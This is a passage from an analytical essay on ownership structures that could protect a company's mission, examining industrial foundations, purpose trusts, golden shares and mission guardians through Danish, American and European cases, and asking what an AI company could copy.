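Danish law requires a foundation that controls a business to publish annual reports and submit to government supervision. The Danish Business Authority checks that the foundation's board follows the law and the charter. It receives audited accounts, which must disclose any deal in which a director had a conflicting interest. In rare cases it has cut directors' fees that it considered excessive.

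The authority cannot overrule a business decision. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include low profits or inefficient management. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, which involved a foundation created to evade creditors. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement.

The authority can therefore protect a public purpose only if the founder wrote one into the charter. If a charter required the company to withdraw any product that endangered large numbers of people, officials could enforce that rule, although they would still have to distinguish a breach from a defensible business judgment. If the charter's only stated purpose is a stable company, the board can risk the public's safety without violating the charter, as long as the product is legal.

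### Survival, debt and managers

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the others, so the paper also compared them separately with large companies and with family firms.

Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting beyond their 40th year, compared with 10% for other companies. Among companies that had survived 30 years, 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

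Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Shareholders' money financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. After the researchers allowed for size, profits and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points against all other companies, 8 points against large ones and 6 points against family firms. Having less debt makes it easier for a company to survive a bad year but leaves it less money to expand.

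Managers stayed longer at foundation-owned companies, at least while business was good. Thomsen and colleagues found that fewer managers left these companies, after adjusting for how many managers each company had. The difference was less than half as large when they compared foundation-owned companies with family firms. After a loss, managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned company than a family firm, perhaps because a family finds it harder to dismiss a relative. In a separate sample, Hansmann and Thomsen found that about 6.5% of companies replaced their chief executive each year, compared with the 17% they cite for American companies.

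The evidence on research spending is poor. Thomsen and colleagues built an index of long-term behaviour from nine measures, and foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for the others. For research, however, the index recorded only whether a company reported any costs, and many unlisted companies reported nothing. On the part of the index that covered investment, including research, foundation-owned companies did no better than family firms. Foundation ownership may free a company to invest for the long run, as its defenders often say, but these data barely test that claim.

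### Are they as profitable as other companies?

In Denmark, foundation-owned companies have been about as profitable as others, and their profits have varied less from year to year. This surprised economists who expected directors with no money at stake to neglect the business. Hansmann and Thomsen caution that foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the Danish comparison, while foundations can refuse to sell. They add that a company short of capital may report high returns because it takes only its best opportunities and passes up other profitable ones. They also note that smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their rivals, while larger ones do better.

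German results are a little less favourable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that foundation-owned companies were financed conservatively and performed somewhat worse financially than matching family firms. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that the German companies used more labour than comparable firms. This could mean that foundations protect jobs, or that nobody presses the companies' managers hard enough to cut costs.

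Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to find out what makes some foundations more effective than others. They scored each foundation from 0 to 5 on features that distance its board from the company, such as separate offices, few shared directors and outside shareholders. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a share of everything the company owns). This is a big difference, because the average return was only 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, while those that shared more earned 3.8%.

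Governance scores from 1998 also predicted profits several years later, but profits in 1998 did not predict later profits or higher scores, so it is less likely that success allowed companies to adopt better governance. The result is still tentative because scores changed so rarely that the researchers had to compare companies with each other. The link disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company.

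Hansmann and Thomsen think distance helps a foundation's directors see themselves as the founder's heirs and judge managers as an owner would. If so, a well-designed foundation focuses its board on profit. Their score measures how closely a foundation imitates a good commercial owner, so a high score would not reassure someone worried about what the company sells.

### Do founders only leave strong companies to foundations?

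Timing explains some of the survival gap. Founders typically hand over a company when it is already about 30 years old, so firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The comparison from age 30 to 60 removes much but not all of this problem, because founders probably choose a foundation for companies they expect to last.

The definition of survival also favours foundations. Thomsen and colleagues counted a company as gone if it went bankrupt or another company absorbed it. Selling a thriving business at a high price therefore counts as a failure, and a foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company cannot sell. The researchers found no clear difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in the yearly chance of disappearing, which suggests that a committed owner matters more than the legal form.

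Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that selection explains the profits. The companies in their sample had been owned by foundations for about four decades on average, and the effect of a founder's good fortune should have faded by then. This argument is reasonable, but they chose only companies that were still sizeable in 2006, which left out any that had declined and closed under a foundation before then.

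Denmark's savings banks came under foundation ownership without a founder choosing it. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become stock corporations owned by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Investigators partly blamed weak oversight by the foundations' directors. The law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's own board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Parliament removed this rule in 2011. Banking is a special industry and 2008 was a terrible year for it, but these cases show that a company can act recklessly even when the foundation that owns it has no owners of its own.

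Thomsen and colleagues warn against forcing companies into foundation ownership. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) argues that efficient business needs the profit motive less than people assume, but still calls converting all companies a bad idea.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation openly used its power over Novo Nordisk. The company had become Europe's most valuable in 2024 on sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. Then its American rival Eli Lilly took market share, and by October 2025 the stock had fallen more than 40% that year, Parameter reported. By then the company had replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts.

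The foundation thought Novo Nordisk's board was moving too slowly, and Fortune (2025) described their quarrel as one over the pace of change. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, replaced Lund at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November.

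Novo Nordisk announced that its four employee-elected directors kept their seats. Danish law gives workers these seats, so even an owner with 77% of the votes could not remove the whole board.

The foundation plainly had control and used it for a commercial purpose. It wanted more aggressive changes to revive the company, BioSpace reports, and the new board would back the chief executive's restructuring plan. The dispute was not about the safety or affordability of Novo Nordisk's drugs. The foundation could fairly say that it was fulfilling its charter, since a failing company would not provide a stable basis for research or money for grants. But an impatient investor with 77% of the votes might have done much the same.

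Outside investors had little influence on the result. Norway's oil fund manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, abstained, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. The criticism was about governance. After the vote, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent, although the board planned to add more, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

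Other foundations were uneasy too. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thought it might damage international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. Hansmann and Thomsen's results also support keeping the two boards largely separate, but they counted shared directors and did not test whether a shared chair was worse.

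The turnover also reached the executive team. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that eight of its members left or announced their departure between spring 2025 and November 2026, including the finance director, who had spent 27 years at the company. Even a foundation that has been a patient owner for decades may lose patience quickly when rivals pull ahead.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

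The Hershey Trust controls The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, to fund a school that Milton Hershey founded for children in need. The trust holds about 80% of the votes, and its trustees choose their own successors. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees planned to sell control of the company. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, and a sale would have let them spread the risk.

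People protested in Hershey, Pennsylvania, where the company provided thousands of jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised charities and was also running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary order in September. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion, but the trustees voted ten to seven to abandon the sale. State lawmakers then required trustees in this position to consider the effect on the local community before selling control of a company.

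The trustees were acting for a charitable purpose, but only by seeking a safer income for the school. Fisher was acting for local workers and businesses, and perhaps for votes. Neither side was trying to protect the public from anything Hershey made. Yet investors did miss a large gain for the sake of people who owned no shares. Officials caused that loss with a court's support, and they had to overrule the trustees to do it.

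The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and concluded that control by the trust was inefficient. The stock had jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after its cancellation. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this evidence comes from one event at one company, and that Hershey's stock beat both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Both sides may be right. Hershey could have been well run even though another firm would have paid more for it, in which case shareholders lost that premium because the company stayed independent.

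### Do these missions ever conflict with investors' interests?

Fried and Reiter argue that such cases should not reassure anyone about AI companies. They study mission guardians, their term for people outside investors' control who may put a company's mission above investors' wishes. In their view, the guardians at Novo Nordisk and Hershey want what investors want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the company's cash for its grants, and Hershey's trustees need Hershey's cash for the school. A trustee who appointed directors to put some other goal ahead of profit would breach a legal duty. Bosch avoids a conflict because, like the clothing company Patagonia, it has no comparable outside investors to override.

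This objection is largely correct, although Fried and Reiter go too far in saying that alignment eliminates the possibility of severe conflict. Hershey's investors lost billions on paper in 2002 when the state put a local interest first. A foundation that must keep control will also turn down a takeover that most other shareholders would welcome, and it may prefer less debt and slower growth than they would. But people who buy shares in such a company can learn all this beforehand and pay less for them, and they do not have to guess whether the owner will one day stop selling the main product.

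Bosch has no outside investors and most of its dividends go to charity, but it still faces commercial pressure from its customers. In 2025 the company announced about 13,000 job cuts as car makers bought fewer of its parts. In 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision, because diesel engine control units that it had supplied to Volkswagen and other car makers since 2008 contained software that allowed illegal emissions.

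### What could an AI company copy?

A foundation could easily keep a majority of the votes in a company that sells shares to investors. Suppose the foundation starts with 100 shares carrying ten votes each, and the company then sells ordinary shares with one vote each. The company could sell 999 ordinary shares, about 91% of all its shares, and the foundation would still have a majority of the votes. Novo Nordisk's outside investors have accepted a minority of the votes for decades.

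However, they accepted it from an owner that wanted the company to make money. An AI company would have to ask investors repeatedly to place the same trust in an owner that might refuse revenue. Thomsen and colleagues expect foundation ownership to suit research-heavy industries with long time horizons, which describes AI well. But they also think the company must be able to pay for much of its own growth. The average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had assets of a little over $500 million. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026 and has since committed hundreds of billions more to computing power. If a company will soon need more money from new investors, they can influence it even without votes.

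If a foundation lives on its company's dividends, halting a product also cuts the money it has for grants, and its directors may hear from the hospitals and laboratories that depend on them. Separating votes from dividends, as Bosch does, would help. So would the diversification that Hershey's trustees wanted, because a foundation with other assets can better afford to have its company earn less. American tax law is also an obstacle to foundation ownership. Since 1969 it has generally barred private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family, from holding more than 20% of a company's votes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent came to control a business by a different route.

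An AI foundation would also need a charter specifying what the company must be willing to give up, and a public authority prepared to enforce it. Danish officials could in principle supervise such a charter, but the Danish companies in these studies provide no example of a foundation giving up a major source of revenue to protect strangers.

Hansmann and Thomsen believe that foundation directors work hard partly because they feel like heirs to a successful entrepreneur, and most Danish foundations in their sample have outlived their founders. At a young AI company, however, the founder may still be the chief executive, so the directors would have to oversee, and perhaps dismiss, the person whose vision they were appointed to preserve.

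## How do purpose trusts and golden shares lock in a mission?

Founders who don't want to leave a company to a foundation can protect its mission by putting the voting shares in a purpose trust, which exists to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They can also give an outsider a golden share, which has little or no economic value but carries a veto or another special power. A trust that chooses the directors has broad but slow influence, while a golden share takes effect immediately, but only on the decisions listed in its terms, which have rarely included what a company sells.

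### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, someone called the settlor gives property to trustees, who must manage it for beneficiaries such as the settlor's children. If the trustees neglect the property, the children can sue. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue. English and American courts traditionally refused to enforce such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, in which case a public official could sue. A Delaware statute now makes noncharitable purpose trusts enforceable too.

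To put a company under a purpose trust, its founders would typically take four steps:

1. As settlors, they write a trust agreement that states the purpose, such as keeping the company independent and its products safe.
2. They name the first trustees and set rules for choosing successors.
3. They transfer shares to the trustees. These may be all the voting shares, or a single share with the right to elect directors.
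4. They name someone who can take the trustees to court for ignoring the purpose.

The trustees then vote the shares. They do not run the company, and the trust agreement binds them rather than the managers.

Delaware allows a purpose trust to have any purpose that is possible to achieve. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025 and also covers older trusts, calls the person who can hold the trustees to that purpose an "enforcer". If the trust agreement names no enforcer, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's trust and company cases, can appoint one. Unless the agreement rules it out, people can also ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but only if their interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public. Few people would obviously meet that requirement if the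 trust were meant to protect all of humanity.

The agreement can also give one person the exclusive right to sue. This spares the trustees repeated hostile lawsuits, but nobody else can act if that person is lazy, loyal to management or afraid of conflict. The Delaware Code (2025) also lets the settlor sue and name enforcers who are not yet born. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025), a bill on business purpose trusts, would forbid trustees from also serving as enforcers. Delaware's section on purpose trusts contains no such ban.

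Under Delaware law, a purpose trust can hold shares forever. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* sets a limit of 110 years for most land held in trust but none for personal property, which includes shares, even those of a company that owns land.

The purpose is harder to protect than the trust itself. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), a court can step in when a purpose becomes unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose, and must then act consistently with what the settlor wanted. A trust can also be modified by agreement while the settlor is alive, under a procedure described in the Delaware General Assembly's summary of the 2025 changes, *HB 103* (2025). Because there are no beneficiaries to object, the main safeguard is that every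 serving enforcer must agree, but the trust agreement can remove that requirement. A purpose trust is therefore well protected against outsiders, but much less so against a founder, trustees and an enforcer who agree to change it.

### Patagonia's two owners

The best-known purpose trust controls Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the company away. In *Earth is now our only shareholder* (Chouinard, 2022), the company explains how they divided it:

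| Owner | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% | Approves directors and changes to the charter |
| Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit | 98% | None | Spends its dividends on environmental causes |

Holdfast cannot vote out a board that cuts its income, so its grant-makers have little power to push the company towards higher profits. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) projected dividends of about $100 million a year, depending on the health of the business. FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report* says the company had transferred $180 million by the time of its 2025 impact report, which is around $60 million a year. Investors with voting shares who had counted on the projection might have demanded changes.

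The trust does not make Patagonia independent of its founding family. The Chouinards choose and oversee the trust's leaders, sit on the company's board and guide Holdfast's giving. Their control is reassuring as long as they care about the environment as much as Yvon Chouinard does, but the published arrangements do not name an outsider who could stop them if they changed their minds.

Patagonia's purpose also leaves its directors with difficult choices. Its chief executive, Ryan Gellert, calls the company "a paradox" because every product uses up natural resources (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard says he's 'working harder than an 87-year-old should'*). The company has removed a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals from its new products, but only 39% of the factories that make its goods paid a living wage in 2024. It was already spending on cleaner materials and environmental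 grants before 2022, so these efforts are weak evidence of what the trust adds.

Patagonia's trust has not had to overrule outside investors either, whereas the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to overrule its owner, Unilever. Chouinard rejected a stock market listing because he thought even well-meaning public companies were under too much pressure to make short-term gains. Unlike the leading AI companies, Patagonia did not need investors' money.

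### How a golden share works

A golden share usually lets its holder veto a takeover, a break-up or sale of the company's main assets, and changes to the parts of the charter that create these protections. Without the third veto, the other shareholders could vote to abolish the golden share. If a company has 100 million ordinary shares and one golden share, the golden shareholder can block a takeover even if every ordinary shareholder votes to accept it.

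Margaret Thatcher's government made golden shares famous in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted to stop foreign or unwelcome buyers from taking over some of them. Ministers could choose whether to block a takeover, and they sometimes allowed one. In 1988 the Treasury let BP take over Britoil, an oil company in which it held a golden share, in return for assurances about the business in Scotland. Another golden share prevented anyone from owning more than 15% of the carmaker Jaguar until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up this protection early, and Ford bought the company for about £1.6 billion.

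### The European Court limits state vetoes

European Union governments can hold golden shares only within narrow limits, because a veto can deter investors from other member states. In 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down French and Portuguese powers over privatised companies but upheld Belgium's vetoes at two energy companies. The Belgian minister could intervene only to protect energy supplies and had to meet a strict deadline, and a court could reverse the decision. The following year the European court ruled against Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting Britain's argument that it was an ordinary feature of company law.

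The Volkswagen Act case of 2007 concerned a law that worked much like a golden share. The Act, passed in 1960, limited any shareholder to 20% of the votes, however many shares they owned. It also raised the majority needed for major decisions from the usual 75% to more than 80%. Lower Saxony owned about 20% of Volkswagen, so it could block these decisions on its own. The state and federal governments could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board.

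Germany defended the law as a protection for workers and small shareholders. The court ruled that the Act restricted the free movement of capital and that Germany had not shown why either group needed the government to have such a strong position. Germany then repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the court had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony therefore kept its veto. It also had the veto throughout the diesel fraud, but could not use it to block the software involved because shareholders do not vote on engine software.

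### Chinese stakes and U.S. Steel

China's government has used small stakes to get more involved in companies' daily business. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which runs the domestic version of TikTok, and named one of its three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in the social network Weibo and in a unit of Alibaba. A director can learn about decisions early and argue against them, which a veto alone does not allow. But Chinese officials could already order these companies to remove content, so it is hard to tell how much influence the shares add. The government also used the stakes largely for political control, which shows that a government may not use a golden share to protect the public.

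The United States took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. U.S. Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close factories without the government's consent, according to Fortune (2025). It also needs consent to cut promised investment or make major changes in where it gets its raw materials, according to S&P Global (2025). Some of these vetoes expire or have exceptions. The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

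Unusually, the charter gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The holder can also appoint one director. In November 2025, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the president chose a Commerce Department lawyer for the seat and let a senior trade official exercise the vetoes.

The threat of a veto seems to have worked within three months of the deal. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then reversed the decision. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary had told the company Trump would use the golden share. U.S. Steel declined to discuss this. If the White House's account is right, the share overrode a commercial decision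 without a formal veto. The reversal probably cost the company little, since it had already promised to keep paying the plant's roughly 800 workers. Granite City's protection runs out in June 2027, and the other plants' in 2035.

The steelworkers' union had feared that Nippon would move jobs to non-union plants, and the golden share does nothing to prevent this, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The union may still gain some leverage, since it no longer has to bargain for protection against moving jobs overseas. But labour experts expected the company to be more cautious about raising pay, because it would need the government's permission to change its investment plans if business got worse.

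### A foundation that can only refuse

Private companies use golden shares too, particularly under steward ownership. In this model, people involved in the business hold the votes but cannot sell the company for their own gain, and profits serve the company's purpose. Typically these stewards have 99% of the votes, and a foundation has the other 1% and a veto over any sale or charter change that would undo the arrangement.

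Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted a version of this in 2018. Its two owners gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it, and the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership, received the veto. The foundation's charter commits it to refuse any change that would restore those rights. Ministers had made no such commitment when they allowed Ford to buy Jaguar. But the foundation has no say over which products Ecosia launches or how much it spends on trees, so the veto would not stop Ecosia's stewards from making poor choices within the rules.

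### A risky launch or a six-month delay

Suppose an AI company plans to launch a product in two weeks, but its safety staff want six months to fix a serious flaw. The product would bring in $500 million a month, so the delay would cost $3 billion in revenue.

A golden share with the usual vetoes would not affect this decision, because a launch is neither a sale nor a charter change. It might matter later if the company delayed the launch, ran short of money and needed a buyer, because the holder could reject one who planned to abandon the mission.

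If the company wrote a stronger golden share that covered product launches, its holder could stop this one the same day, provided someone told them about the flaw. But the holder could not move engineers to the problem, replace the chief executive, borrow money to cover the lost revenue or make managers spend the six months fixing the flaw. Managers might return half a year later with the same product and much less cash, and blame the holder for both. They might also release the product as a series of small updates, each too minor to need consent. A veto over launches would be useless if the product were already on sale, because keeping it on sale requires no new decision.

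Now suppose a purpose trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. If all four favour the delay, they can win the vote four to three. They can also order and fund the safety work, dismiss a chief executive who resists and withdraw products already on sale. The trust influences all of these decisions through the directors it appointed.

The weakness is that trustees choose directors but do not control their votes. If two of the four directors they chose favor a launch, the board approves it by five to two. The trustees can replace those two, but if finding new ones takes a month, customers will have had the product for two weeks. A new board could withdraw an online service, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

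A company could combine the two powers by letting a trust both appoint directors and veto a short list of dangerous decisions. Patagonia's trust has a limited version of this arrangement, with the power to approve directors and charter changes. Anthropic also has single shares with special powers, known as Class T and Class F. Whoever holds such powers must still be willing to use them when doing so would cost other people $3 billion, and the British ministers' record suggests that legal power does not guarantee that willingness.

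### Should a government hold a golden share in an AI company?

In June 2026 Trump said the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. The following month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Sam Altman's proposal that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. OpenAI hoped this would ease political pressure over its models' risks and over whether ordinary Americans should share in the profits, according to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake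 in Firm* (2026).

An equity stake is nearly the opposite of a golden share. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, but ordinary shares would give the government only 5% of the votes and no veto. If a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, taxpayers would lose $5 billion, so the government would have a financial reason to oppose the delay. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

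A true golden share would give the government power without that financial interest. The government could block a dangerous release, or a sale to a hostile buyer, without proving that the company had broken a law. The share would also bind future owners. The Granite City case suggests a company may give way as soon as the government threatens a veto. Since much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who own no shares, there is a reasonable case for giving their elected government a say.

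The main objection is that governments change, and some officials may use a veto for favours or revenge. In the Bloomberg Law article that Portside republished, Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called U.S. Steel's golden share "a wild card" in the hands of a president without a settled commitment to unions. The danger is greater at an AI company. Anyone who worries that advanced AI could help a few leaders seize a state should be reluctant to give a president a private veto and a board seat at a company building it.

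A narrower golden share would reduce this danger. A technical agency could hold it, use it only against models that crossed published danger thresholds, and answer to a court within a fixed time, much as the Belgian minister had to. But in writing those rules, lawmakers would have written most of a licensing law, which would also bind the company's competitors if passed.

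## What happens when mission guardians override investors?

Founders can give a trust, a foundation or the holder of a golden share the power to put a mission above profit, but they can't make anyone use it well. Legal scholars usually predict that mission guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, costing investors a fortune and damaging the mission as well. Much of their evidence comes from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

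### Why guardians might do too little

A company can reward managers for higher profits by giving them shares. Fried and Reiter point out that it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because that goal is too open-ended. Guardians therefore gain nothing personally by standing firm, and they would have to resist people who control things the company needs.

The most obvious limit on mission guardians' power is money. Roberto Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, wrote that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs as much cash as OpenAI does. Gad Weiss (2025), in the working paper *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, notes that venture capital funds often pay out in stages. Suppose a start-up has enough money for 18 months and its guardians hold back its only product for a year. When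 it asks for more, it will have no sales and six months of money left, and investors can make a faster schedule a condition of the next payment. Weiss adds that large technology partners can apply similar pressure, and that a founder the company can't do without can block a safety policy.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic restrained their shareholders but left the people they pay partly in shares free to push for profit. It calls these people "superstakeholders" because they have large stakes in future profits, and argues that a drift toward profit may be inevitable.

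This prediction is plausible but hard to test. A board that never objects may have given in to pressure, or its managers may have been careful enough that it had nothing to object to.

### Why they might do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that the same lack of incentives can also make guardians reckless, because they are neither rewarded for success nor penalized for failure. If guardians choose their own successors and investors cannot remove them, they are "agents without principals". A guardian who cares passionately about a cause, or enjoys taking a public stand, can act without weighing the downsides or checking that the plan will work.

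The purpose of such an arrangement is to let guardians sacrifice profit, so harm to investors alone would not prove that it had failed. Fried and Reiter test for what they call "double trouble", in which guardians both hurt investors and achieve the opposite of their mission. They know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as failures. Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

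### Unilever's bargain with Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $43.60 a share, beating a $38 offer from a group led by Cohen, according to van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share control with an independent board:

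| | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board of 11 | Nine, who chose their own successors | Two, including the chief executive |
| Responsibilities | Social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving | Finances, operations and everything else |
| Strongest power | Blocking uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand | Appointing the chief executive, who directed the staff |

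Unilever could not remove an independent director, because removal required a majority of the nine. But it was unclear where each side's powers ended. Selling ice cream in a particular country is an operational matter, but licensing the brand there also affects its integrity. German law specifies who breaks a tie on a divided board, whereas Van den Hoek found that this agreement had no guidance on resolving such conflicts and no procedure for revising the structure.

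For about 20 years the two sides settled their differences in private. In 2008, according to the board's later court filings, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that was important to the local economy. The directors objected, and Unilever kept it open. If that account is right, the guardians managed, without a public fight, to make an investor bear a cost for the sake of outsiders.

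### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel captured in 1967, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the independent board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. The company then removed the territories from Zinger's licence, but he kept supplying them. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location.

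On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a promise to keep the brand in Israel through a different arrangement. The independent directors told NBC that the promise did not reflect their position and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, so at least six told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Zinger sued, Unilever faced further claims in Israel and the United States, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that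 September.

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Fried and Reiter say Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but these figures do not show that it cost billions, because neither isolates the effect of the boycott. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement, and in the following six months it made an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. Gioino reports that the states sold almost $1 billion of investments, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion.

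### Unilever's way round the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose license to sell the ice cream was about to expire. It gave him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, using the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board voted five to two to sue Unilever, but a judge refused to block the deal and called the alleged harm "too speculative". They settled that December, with Unilever agreeing to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Unilever later promised at least $2 million a year for ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides soon quarrelled over which charities should get the money, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found Unilever's objections reasonable. That November the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza. The directors later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism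 of Donald Trump and removing a chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned.

Fried and Reiter overstate slightly when they conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The directors did suffer a serious defeat, because they failed to stop ice cream sales that were already under way in the territories and made it harder for anyone to stop them later. But they also won some concessions, as Zinger did not get the English-language trademarks and the farmers were promised at least $20 million.

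It is also unclear whether the licence was within their remit. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk, and that its charter described the mission as "nonpartisan". However, the mission statement quoted by van den Hoek also includes eliminating injustice in international communities and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace. Language this broad lets later directors choose causes that the founders and the buyer never discussed, and a mission to benefit all of humanity gives guardians even more freedom.

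### Magnum replaces the directors

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, and it completed the separation in December 2025, leaving The Magnum Ice Cream Company as the new owner of Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever partly wanted to escape the independent directors. Unilever also had an ordinary business reason. Van den Hoek reports that its profit margin on ice cream was less than half that on categories such as personal care.

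During the spin-off, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on independent directors' service, including past years. This disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees.

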